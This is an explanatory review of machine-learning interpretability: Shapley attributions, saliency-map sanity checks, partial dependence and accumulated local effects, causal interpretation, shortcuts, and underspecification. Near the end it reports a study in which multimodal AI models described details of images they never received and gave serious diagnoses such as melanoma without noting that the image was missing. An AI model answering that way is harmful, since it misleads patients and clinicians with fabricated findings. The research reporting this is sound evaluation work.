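| Shapley value, link broken | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value, link kept | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The three models make the same predictions for all realistic patients, so any method that considers only those patients has to give the models the same score. That score describes the data rather than the individual models. Distinguishing A from B requires testing them on cases that never occur.

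Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for breaking the statistical link between the inputs being held fixed and the inputs being averaged over. No matter how the inputs are related in the world, each one is a cause of the model's output, and you find the effect of a cause by setting its value and letting the others vary as they normally would. Lundberg and Lee's theory kept the link, but the averages it requires are hard to compute, so their software broke the link as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the theory should have broken it too.

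Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the answer depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model on health-survey data to predict death within five years, and left out body mass index. Shapley values that accounted for correlations between inputs still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it is correlated with inputs the model used. That would mislead someone debugging the model, but might alert someone worried that the model was using a forbidden input indirectly.

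They also tried both kinds on two practical tasks. For a model of loan defaults, they changed each applicant's highest-ranked inputs to the average value. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from Shapley values with the link broken. This was almost bound to happen, since in a linear model those values are exactly the effects of changing each input to its average. In the second, more informative task, they used real measurements of gene activity to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick only one gene from a correlated group. Rankings from Shapley values that kept the link found more of the 40 genes.

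*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that keeping the link makes the attributions depend on which columns the analyst includes, even columns the model ignores. If the records held a third copy of the blood test, the share of x₁ in model A would fall from a half to a third, even though A had not changed.

Breaking the link between inputs again produces impossible cases. Borgonovo and colleagues computed SHAP values for their regression model, and for one house with a recorded value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0, the property-tax variable had an attribution of 448. SHAP calculated this figure by combining the house's details with those of other houses, and the model valued one of the combinations at about −1,000. The attribution may accurately describe how the model behaves, but it is useless to anyone who wants to know about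 real houses.

Researchers still disagree on this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the definition of v as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based explanation, and lists authors who recommend opposite answers. For finding what a trained model relies on, the case for breaking the link seems stronger, provided someone checks that the result doesn't come from absurd cases.

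### Saliency maps and randomised networks

Anyone can check an attribution for model A against its formula, but a real image classifier has no known correct attribution to check against, so people long judged saliency maps by whether they looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a better test, based on the idea that if a map explains what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map.

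"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an input a model relies on, change when the model's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. The test randomised a trained network one layer at a time, from the output back, until every layer was random, comparing the new maps with the originals at each stage. Maps from plain gradients changed, as they should, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation produces attractive maps by setting negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, but its maps showed no change however much of the network was randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model.

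With integrated gradients, the ranking of pixels from most negative to most positive lost all resemblance to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the outline of the bird in one test picture was still visible after several more stages of randomization, so a person looking at the map could have thought little had changed.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as if the network had recognised it.

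In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the choice of pictures may explain these results. When a picture contains one digit on an empty background, a map has little else to highlight, whether or not the network is trained. They made pictures with both a digit and a shape, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape, each with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both methods gave different maps for a random network. In pictures that paired two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, both methods again highlighted the object that determined the label.

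Guided backpropagation maps can therefore depend on the model. But Yona and Greenfeld rely mainly on looking at example maps, and Adebayo and colleagues' result still matters for ordinary photographs of a single object. A map that would look the same for an untrained network is no evidence that the trained one has learned anything sensible.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that a map is faithful, as Yona and Greenfeld point out. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the weight test and found that the maps changed for every method that leaves the gradients unmodified. One explanation it offers is that random weights make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier. A map could then change because of the noise, even if it wasn't faithful to begin with.

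Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that a saliency map that traces edges looks like a good explanation whatever the network is doing, because edges stand out to people. They want researchers to use a map to form a hypothesis, then test that hypothesis by other means. For example, if a map suggests that a classifier recognises cats by their ears, researchers could cover the ears in many pictures and check whether the classifier still labels the pictures as cats.

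### When methods disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. An interviewee described a loan refusal where one method indicated that a bankruptcy had made refusal more likely and another indicated the opposite.

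To see how often explanation methods disagree, Krishna and colleagues applied LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods to models of tables, text and images. One of their measures is the share of inputs that appear in both methods' lists of the k most important inputs. Stricter measures also require the inputs to have the same rank or the same sign. When they compared the top 11 words for a network that classified news stories, most pairs of methods had the same word in fewer than 10% of the positions on their lists. On images, LIME and SHAP ranked regions similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but two of the gradient methods ranked individual pixels with a correlation of only 0.001.

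Agreement looked better on the COMPAS data, where the comparison covered the top five inputs. But that data has only seven inputs, so any two lists of five must share at least three.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. On the COMPAS data, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients agreed closely with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. A simple example is the model 2x₁ + x₂ for a case with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 3. The gradients are 2 and 1, which ranks x₁ first. Multiplied by the inputs, they become 0.2 and 3, which ranks x₂ first. Both rankings are correct, because a small change in x₁ affects the output more than an equal change in x₂, while x₂ contributes more to the total.

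But users may not know which of these questions they are asking. Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. That would reduce some confusion for users, but two methods that agree can both be misleading.

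### An impossibility theorem and its limits

Some failures remain even when the method is well chosen and computed exactly. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can be zero for an input that matters to a prediction and nonzero for one that doesn't. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a broader result about methods that are both "complete" and "linear", which include SHAP and integrated gradients.

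A method is complete if its attributions always add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction:

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)].

This property can mislead even when there is only one input. Suppose a lender's score depends on income alone, rising until income reaches $60,000 and then falling slightly. The average score is 50, and an applicant who earns $80,000 scores 70, so income must get an attribution of +20, the difference between the two. The applicant may conclude that earning more would raise the score, but it would lower the score. Another applicant, who scores exactly 50, would see an attribution of zero for income, even though the score depends entirely on it.

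Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. The theorem also assumes that the input can vary continuously around the case in question and that the baseline includes some values further away. Finally, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with a range of simple behaviours elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition but linear models don't, which is why several methods got A, B and C right.

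The proof generalises the income example. It keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes its behaviour far away until the average prediction gives any desired attribution. A model in which more income helps can therefore have the same attributions as one in which it hurts, so no one can tell them apart from the attributions alone. If a test based on attributions detects harmful increases with probability p in every model that has them, it must also raise a false alarm with probability at least p in some model that doesn't, so in the worst case it does no better than random guessing.

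This describes the worst case, and training might never produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. Then they checked whether the attributions could have predicted whether raising an input would raise the output, or which inputs the output was most sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

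The image results may understate how well the methods work, because the experiment treated each pixel as a separate input, and people usually read a saliency map by region. The experiment also tested whether SHAP can predict the effect of a small change, but SHAP compares a case with the average case and was never meant to do this. People do use it that way, however. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

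They propose deciding what one wants to know, then testing it directly by running the model many times. To find out whether a model is sensitive to an input, they change that input at random within the range of interest and check whether the output moves. If the output can't change faster than some known rate, they can calculate how many runs are enough. In their example, they test whether changes of up to 5% in ten pixels, where a watermark might be, can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs give a better than 90% chance of detecting this, with no false alarms. For a single input, their formula gives a 92% chance after five runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, so the method can't search every combination of pixels in a photograph.

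Changing one input at a time is often practical for tabular data. A researcher could have changed each of the 46 inputs in the larger pneumonia dataset in turn for every test patient, though some of the altered records would have described unlikely patients. Unlike a permutation score, the results would also have shown whether each input raised or lowered the predicted risk.

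## Finding what association a model has inferred

Two models can give asthma the same permutation importance even if it raises the predicted risk in one and lowers it in the other. In logistic regression, a doctor can tell the direction of the effect from the coefficient, which is the change in log odds when an input rises by one unit and the others stay the same. A coefficient of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, and −0.7 roughly halves them. An additive model gives a curve for each input. A neural network or a large collection of trees gives neither, so researchers calculate similar curves from its predictions.

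### Average curves and what they hide

The most popular of these curves is the partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. To find the height of the curve at age 50, a researcher changes every patient's recorded age to 50, leaves the other inputs alone, runs the model and averages the predictions. Repeating this for other ages traces the curve. In symbols, the partial dependence of a model f on x at the value v is

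PD(v) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(v, cᵢ),

where cᵢ is everything else recorded about case i. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, the plot recovers the function for x exactly, apart from a vertical shift.

It can fail on other models. Suppose patients with one variant of a gene do better on a drug, and patients with the other variant do better without it. Let x be +1 for patients who take the drug and −1 for those who don't, and let z be +1 or −1 depending on the variant. Suppose x and z are independent and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Both the outcome and the model's prediction equal f = xz.

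Shuffling x raises the mean squared error from 0 to 2, so the model's predictions depend on the drug. But when x is +1, the average prediction is the average of z, which is 0, and when x is −1, it is the average of −z, which is also 0. The partial dependence plot is therefore a flat line at zero, and someone who saw only the plot would conclude that the predictions don't depend on the drug.

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed drawing a separate curve for each case, called an individual conditional expectation curve, before averaging. The curve for patient i plots f(v, cᵢ) against v. In the drug example, the curves for patients with z = +1 have a slope of +1, and the others have a slope of −1. The partial dependence plot is the average of all the curves.

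A trained model's average response to an input can hide opposite effects in different cases. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which an input lowered the outcome by 5 per unit when another input was negative and raised it by 5 per unit otherwise. They trained boosted trees on the data. The partial dependence plot, which averages over all cases, suggested that the input hardly mattered, but the curves for individual cases split into a rising group and a falling group. They also examined a random forest that predicted house prices around Boston. On average, the age of the homes in an area made little difference to the predicted price. But the curves for individual areas suggested that predictions rose with age where homes had more rooms than the median and fell with age where they had fewer.

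Doctors could have the same problem with a model that recommends surgery. *Evidence Based Gait Analysis Interpretation Tools (EB-GAIT)* gives the example of a stiff ankle, which may be a reason to lengthen the calf muscle. This reason may be stronger at some ages than at others, and a partial dependence plot for ankle motion would not show this.

If the individual curves are all parallel, the input doesn't interact with any other input in the model. When they aren't, a researcher may want to know which other input is responsible. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008) offers a measure for each pair of inputs, called the H-statistic. It compares the partial dependence on both inputs together with the sum of their separate partial dependences, after shifting each to average zero:

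H² = Σ [PD(x, z) − PD(x) − PD(z)]² ÷ Σ PD(x, z)².

The sums run over the cases in the data. H² is 0 if the inputs contribute separately. In the drug example, both separate curves are zero, so H² is 1 and the inputs matter only in combination. A pair can have a high H² but little influence on the predictions, because the statistic leaves out everything else in the model. H² is rarely exactly 0 in practice, so *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* recommends retraining the model on artificial data without interactions to see what values arise by chance.

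A strong interaction in an accurate model may not exist in the world. If x and z are nearly equal in every case, then x² and xz are nearly equal too, and a model can use either one without losing accuracy, though only xz is an interaction. If the model uses xz, the H-statistic would describe the model correctly, but a scientist who concluded that x and z interact in the world could be wrong.

### Inputs that move together

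Partial dependence has the same weakness as shuffling. Setting every patient's age to 10 creates records of ten-year-olds who have smoked for forty years, and the average includes the model's predictions for them.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, shows how badly correlated predictors can distort partial dependence plots. He simulated 200 cases in which x₁ and x₂ were almost equal and the outcome was x₁ + x₂² plus some noise, trained a neural network on them, and repeated this 50 times with new data. The networks explained about 97% of the variation in the outcome, nearly the most that the noise allowed. Yet on many of the repetitions, their partial dependence plots were too inaccurate to be of much use. The plotted value for a low x₁ averaged in predictions for cases with a low x₁ and a high x₂, and the training data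 contained nothing like those cases. Testing on ordinary held-out cases would not have exposed the problem, because x₁ and x₂ are almost equal in those too.

An obvious remedy, averaging only over real cases in which x₁ is close to the chosen value, mixes the effects of both inputs because x₂ is also close to that value in those cases. The resulting curve is close to x₁ + x₁², but the correct curve for x₁ is a straight line.

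Apley's solution is a method called accumulated local effects. A researcher first divides the range of x₁ into intervals, usually with about the same number of cases in each. For every case in an interval, she runs the model twice, with x₁ at the top of the interval and at the bottom, and takes the difference. She averages the differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right:

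ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(bₖ, cᵢ) − f(bₖ₋₁, cᵢ)] − constant.

Here bₖ₋₁ and bₖ are the edges of interval k, nₖ is the number of cases in it, and the outer sum stops at the interval that contains v. The constant shifts the curve so that its average is zero.

Each case moves only a short distance from its real value, so the model seldom has to predict for anything very strange. And because each difference compares a case with itself, the other input cancels out:

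(bₖ + x₂²) − (bₖ₋₁ + x₂²) = bₖ − bₖ₋₁.

Adding these up gives the correct straight line. In all 50 repetitions, the accumulated curves were close to the truth. They also take less computation, since the model makes two predictions per case, while a partial dependence plot with 50 points needs 50 per case. *BRP-GABLE* (2026) uses the method to show how each continuous input, divided into 20 intervals, affects the predicted hazard in survival data.

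But accumulated local effects are still averages, so they are also flat in the drug example. They can also differ from partial dependence when inputs both interact and correlate. Apley considers the model x₁x₂, where both inputs follow a bell curve around zero and are positively correlated. The partial dependence on x₁ is flat, but the accumulated curve is U-shaped. This is because raising x₁ lowers the prediction when x₂ is negative and raises it when x₂ is positive, and x₂ usually has the same sign as x₁. Apley thinks it hardly matters which curve is better, since nobody should interpret either without looking at the interaction.

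### An association that changes sign

A coefficient can also change sign when a developer adds or removes other inputs. In the flu example from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the weight on vaccination can change sign this way. Made-up figures for 1,000 old people and 1,000 young people show how.

| | Vaccinated people who caught flu | Unvaccinated people who caught flu |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
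| Young | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Everyone | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) |

Within each age group, vaccinated people had half the risk of flu that unvaccinated people had, but they caught flu more often overall because most of them were old. A logistic regression fitted only on vaccination status gives vaccination a coefficient of about +0.17. Adding age changes the coefficient to about −0.8. Neither model is wrong, and the first correctly predicts a risk of 8.4% for a vaccinated person of unknown age.

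It is easy to confuse what a model computes, what is true of the data, and what would happen if someone intervened, for instance by vaccinating everybody. The model without age predicts a higher risk for vaccinated people. In the data, vaccinated people caught flu more often overall but less often within each age group. That model's positive coefficient for vaccination correctly describes the model and the overall data, but it doesn't show what vaccination does, so it would be a bad reason to stop vaccinating people. The asthma rule could be misread in the same way.

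Counterfactual explanations make the confusion especially tempting, because they sound like advice. Such an explanation gives a small change to a case that would have changed the model's decision, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". A program finds it by searching for the altered case x′ that minimises

d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) being the desired decision,

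where d measures the size of the change. Anyone with access to the model can check the result by running it on x′. But it describes the model's behaviour at only one other point, so it doesn't show whether a still higher income would help or hurt.

Several different changes may also reverse the same prediction. For a patient in the drug example with x = z = +1, changing either input reverses it, and the two changes are the same size, but the patient can stop taking the drug and can't change their genes. The developer therefore has to decide which inputs the search may alter. They also have to decide how to compare changes in different units, such as a year of age and a thousand dollars of income.

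Even a change that a person can make may affect only the prediction. Like the borrowers who ask for a higher credit limit, an applicant in *Importance of Interpretability* returns her third credit card to raise her score, then orders a new one after getting the loan. A counterfactual explanation of the flu model that omits age could show that a vaccinated person's predicted risk would have been lower without the vaccine. She should ignore this explanation, even though it describes the model correctly.

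### When a partial dependence plot shows a cause

In the flu example, the partial dependence of a model that includes age does give the effect of intervening. Suppose the model has learned the four risks for old and young people exactly. Setting everyone to vaccinated gives an average risk of (10% + 2%)/2 = 6%, and setting everyone to unvaccinated gives (20% + 4%)/2 = 12%. If age is the only reason, apart from the vaccine itself, that vaccinated and unvaccinated people differ in risk, we should expect a rate of 6% if everyone were vaccinated and 12% if no one were.

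*Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) points out that partial dependence has the same formula as the back-door adjustment, a standard way to estimate a causal effect without an experiment. The partial dependence on an input x can therefore estimate the causal effect of x on the outcome if the other inputs account for every common cause of the two, none of those inputs is an effect of x, and the model's predictions are close to the true averages.

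Each condition can fail in the flu example. If people with weak immune systems are more likely both to get vaccinated and to catch flu, adjusting for age alone is not enough. If the records include each person's antibody level after the vaccination date, the plot would hold antibodies fixed while changing vaccination, and the vaccine might appear useless because it works by raising antibodies. Adding an input can therefore make a model more accurate but make its partial dependence plot worse for estimating the vaccine's effect. Test scores cannot show whether the conditions hold, so someone has to know how the inputs affect one another.

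Sometimes people want to know the effect of a variable when a later step is held fixed, which Zhao and Hastie call a controlled direct effect. The pneumonia doctors, for example, needed to know the effect of asthma without the intensive care that followed it.

The direct effect and the total effect can point in opposite directions. In the Boston data, houses further from the main employment centres cost more. But Zhao and Hastie plotted individual curves from a random forest, which show how the predicted price changes with distance when an area's other features are held fixed. On these curves, prices fell with distance, mainly close to the city. They suggest that people will pay more to live near the centre if everything else is equal, but that central districts may have disadvantages, such as more crime.

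They treat such plots only as a source of hypotheses. In the same data, predicted prices barely changed with air pollution until it reached a certain level, then dropped sharply. The drop appeared in more than one kind of model, but they say a common cause missing from the data could still explain it. In data on cars, three algorithms gave different results on whether slower acceleration goes with better or worse fuel economy once other features are fixed. The effect was small, and a researcher who had trained only one model might have reported the effect's direction with too much confidence.

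Explaining only the model is easier. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”*, notes that no hidden common cause can distort an input's effect on the prediction, because the inputs alone determine the prediction. Some ambiguity remains if the inputs affect one another. Suppose a model's output is x₂, but in the world x₁ helps to determine x₂. Typing a new x₁ into the model changes nothing, while changing x₁ in the world would change x₂ and therefore the output. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) shows that partial dependence measures the effect of typing in a new value. It also proposes plots that include changes in the other inputs that the new value would cause, but to draw them a researcher must supply a causal model of the inputs.

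### Testing an inferred association by experiment

The most convincing test of whether an association is causal is to intervene. Weilert, Brennan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility* for an interaction that a neural network had learned from DNA. Cells pack much of their DNA tightly around proteins, and other proteins help open it by attaching to short sequences called motifs. The network learned to predict how open each stretch of DNA is in mouse embryonic stem cells, using only the sequence.

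To find out what the network had learned about a motif, the researchers measured its effect in two ways. They inserted it into random sequences and averaged the change in the prediction, as a partial dependence plot does over cases. They also altered the motif where it occurs in the genome, which is more like an individual curve. Strong versions of one motif had an effect about 35% larger in the genome than in random sequences, and weak versions had an effect roughly three times as large. Most of the difference came from interactions with neighbouring motifs. The network predicted that identical copies of a motif would have very different effects depending on their distance from a strong neighbour.

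Weilert and colleagues tested this in a stretch of DNA that contains two identical copies of a motif, one close to several other motifs and one further away. They used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable one copy or the other by changing two of its letters, then measured how open the DNA was. Disabling the distant copy made the DNA slightly less open, while disabling the copy near the other motifs reduced openness more than threefold. At another site they disabled two motifs separately and together, and found that the pair contributed more than the sum of their individual effects, as the network had predicted.

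The effect sizes differed somewhat from the predictions, but the pattern was right at both sites. This is good evidence that the network had learned something about how cells work, but much weaker evidence that the rule holds across the genome, since the editing covered only two sites, with one edited cell line for each mutation. The researchers acknowledge this, and warn that the network may be less reliable when they change several motifs at once, because the altered sequences may be unlike its training data.

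A test from cancer research involved a similar interaction. Many tumours escape the immune system because they display too few of the molecules that would let it recognise them. *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025) describes how researchers at Google and Yale used a model of single cells to simulate more than 4,000 drugs in two settings. One had low levels of interferon, an immune-signalling protein, and the other had no immune signals. The model predicted that a drug called silmitasertib would strongly increase the display of these molecules with low levels of interferon but barely increase it without immune signals.

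In laboratory tests on a type of human cell absent from the training data, the drug alone had no effect and a low dose of interferon had a modest one. Together they increased the display by about 50%. The researchers didn't need to look inside the model to find this association, because they could compare its predictions with and without the immune signals. Of the many drugs the model picked, Azizi and Perozzi give laboratory results for only this one, so the success doesn't show how often such predictions are right. The tests were also on cells, not patients.

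## Whether high accuracy hides reliance on the wrong inputs

The asthma rule in the pneumonia study concerned a medical fact about the patient, but a model can also rely on something with no medical meaning, such as the lettering a hospital adds to the corner of its X-rays. Researchers call this a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the answer in the available data but is not what the developers wanted the model to use. If the held-out examples contain the same cue, relying on it raises the model's accuracy on them. Reports of shortcuts are common, but some give much stronger evidence than others that the model relied on one. Researchers have found shortcuts by testing models on data from elsewhere, altering the inputs, or examining the model itself.

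### X-rays from different hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and Indiana University. A network trained on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

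Different patients or equipment might explain such a drop, but the network could also have been using the hospital to predict pneumonia. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health, so giving every Mount Sinai patient the higher risk, without looking at the lungs, would have scored 0.861. A network could easily have done this, since another network trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images.

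To test whether the pneumonia network was relying on which hospital an image came from, Zech and colleagues changed the share of pneumonia cases in each hospital's training images. When one hospital's share was ten times the other's, the network scored higher on held-out images than when the shares were equal, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. This is good evidence that the network had learned to recognise the hospital. It may have done so using the markers that technicians place beside a patient to show left and right, which saliency maps highlighted.

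A more extreme version appeared early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers had few X-rays of infected patients, so they often took these from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. Any difference between the two collections could predict the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that classifiers trained this way looked accurate but failed at new hospitals. Saliency maps, and X-rays that a separate neural network had redrawn to change the prediction, showed that the classifiers relied on cues such as text markers more than on signs of disease.

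DeGrave and colleagues warn that a good score at a new hospital doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the same shortcut may work there. Suppose hospitals everywhere use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to stand. A network that relied on recognising portable X-rays would do well at all of them, but it couldn't distinguish a bedridden patient with COVID-19 from one without it.

People can also check the data for shortcuts before training a model on them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each recognise a single property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images in a collection from the others, a model trained on that collection could use the property as a shortcut. In the paper's tests, sharpness and contrast each distinguished the COVID-19 images in COVIDx, a popular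 collection that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. The method can find only the properties it tests for, and it doesn't show whether a particular model used them.

### The source tag on the horse pictures

Around 1900, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, but he was responding to unintended cues from his questioners. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) borrowed his name for models that are right for the wrong reason in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. One of their examples was an image classifier that did well on held-out pictures of horses.

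The researchers made heat maps by working back from the classifier's output and dividing the score among the pixels. On many horse pictures, the heat maps highlighted a line of text in the corner that named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the benchmark had this tag. When they removed it from a picture, the classifier no longer detected a horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

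This is one of the clearest successes of inspecting a model. The heat maps revealed a cue people had not been looking for, and altering the pictures proved the classifier depended on it. Lapuschkin and colleagues also used a program to sort similar maps into groups, so a person needs to look at only a few from each group instead of inspecting thousands by eye. Someone still has to recognise that a group is suspicious, which is easy when the cue is a line of text but might be much harder when it is a faint change in brightness.

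### Equally accurate models that behave differently

A model may rely on a shortcut even when the same data could have produced an equally accurate model that doesn't. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue that this is common. They use the term underspecification for cases where several models are about equally accurate, like the three that used two copies of a blood test differently, and the training procedure returns one of them more or less arbitrarily.

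Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. Let S be the number of people who can still catch the disease, I the number infected, N the population, β the transmission rate, and D the average number of days a person stays infectious. The number infected changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D.

At first almost everyone can still catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine only this difference. It is 0.2 per day if β = 0.6 and D = 2.5, and also if β = 0.3 and D = 10, so both versions fit the early data equally well. But about 6% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version, and about 30% in the second.

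D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On the standard test pictures, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard pictures was almost no help in predicting how well it would do on the pixelated ones. A larger classifier trained on much more data had the same problem, though its accuracy fell less.

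The experiment shows that the copies had learned different things, but not which cues each one used. Other experiments in the same paper tested for particular cues. In one, the researchers trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. For many professions, they checked whether each version rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". They then correlated the differences between the two ratings with the share of women who work in each profession. The correlation was about 0.3 in some versions and about 0.7 in others, although all of them did about equally well on the ordinary test.

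The most practical example used the hospital records of 703,782 patients to predict sudden kidney injury. Doctors diagnose this from blood tests, which they order more often, and at unusual hours, for patients who worry them, so a model can learn from a test's timing as well as its result. When D'Amour and colleagues shifted the times in the records and removed tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis, all 15 of their models became less accurate, by different amounts. Two models that differed only in their random seed changed their decisions for mostly different patients and times. In a preliminary test, a model trained without the times did just as well on the ordinary held-out data, so the models had not needed to rely on timing.

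D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases like the asthma rule, where any model that ignores the misleading pattern must score a little worse on the available data. With underspecification, developers can rule out the shortcut without losing held-out accuracy, but only if they know what the shortcut is.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, look for the alternatives deliberately. They train several models at once and add a penalty when two of them respond to the same changes in the input. The penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between the models' gradients,

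cos²(∇f₁(x), ∇f₂(x)),

which is 0 when the gradients are at right angles and 1 when they point the same way. Another penalty stops the models from satisfying this requirement with changes that never occur in natural pictures. For questions about photographs, the method produced three models that gave the same answers to most questions but relied on different parts of the picture. Teney and colleagues conclude that held-out accuracy can't identify which model will work best elsewhere. Someone has to choose using other data or knowledge of the task.

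### Questions about pictures that aren't there

Newer AI systems answer written questions about images, and researchers judge them by benchmarks of such questions. The most direct way to check whether the systems rely on the images is to ask the same questions without them. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026) did this with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images, and between 60% and 99% on individual benchmarks.

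These percentages are a little misleading, because guessing also scores points. One of the medical benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that got 75% right with the images and 50% without them would have kept two-thirds of its accuracy while doing no better than guessing. On a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 got 61.5% right with images and about 44% without. It kept 71% of its accuracy, but only 57% of its margin over guessing. That is still a lot for questions meant to test whether a model can interpret a microscope image.

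The models usually did not mention that the image was missing. In a separate test with 200 questions about missing images, the models Asadi and colleagues tried described details of the images more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro for diagnoses from missing medical images, it often gave serious conditions such as melanoma. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, someone reading the answer might not notice.

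Their most striking result came from a model that cannot process images. They took a text-only version of Qwen-2.5 with 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and trained it on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, the largest benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model must have relied on the wrong inputs, because it had no access to the X-rays. It still scored so well because the held-out questions followed the same patterns as the training questions.

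The frontier models may still have used the X-rays they received, even if they could guess the answers from the wording. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images. Removing the image shows whether a question tests vision, but to find out whether the model uses the image, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes.

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 on picture quizzes from two medical journals, with and without the pictures. Without them, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81% to 68% on *New England Journal of Medicine* questions, but only from 87% to 83% on *JAMA* questions. The questions also describe the patient, so a good doctor might answer some of them without the picture too.

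A stricter test used 175 questions that clinicians agreed required the picture. GPT-5 got 66% right with the picture and 38% without it, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Gu and colleagues then replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Without the picture, GPT-5 now did no better than guessing, so it had probably been using the original options. It may have seen the published questions during training, or the original options may have contained clues to the answer.

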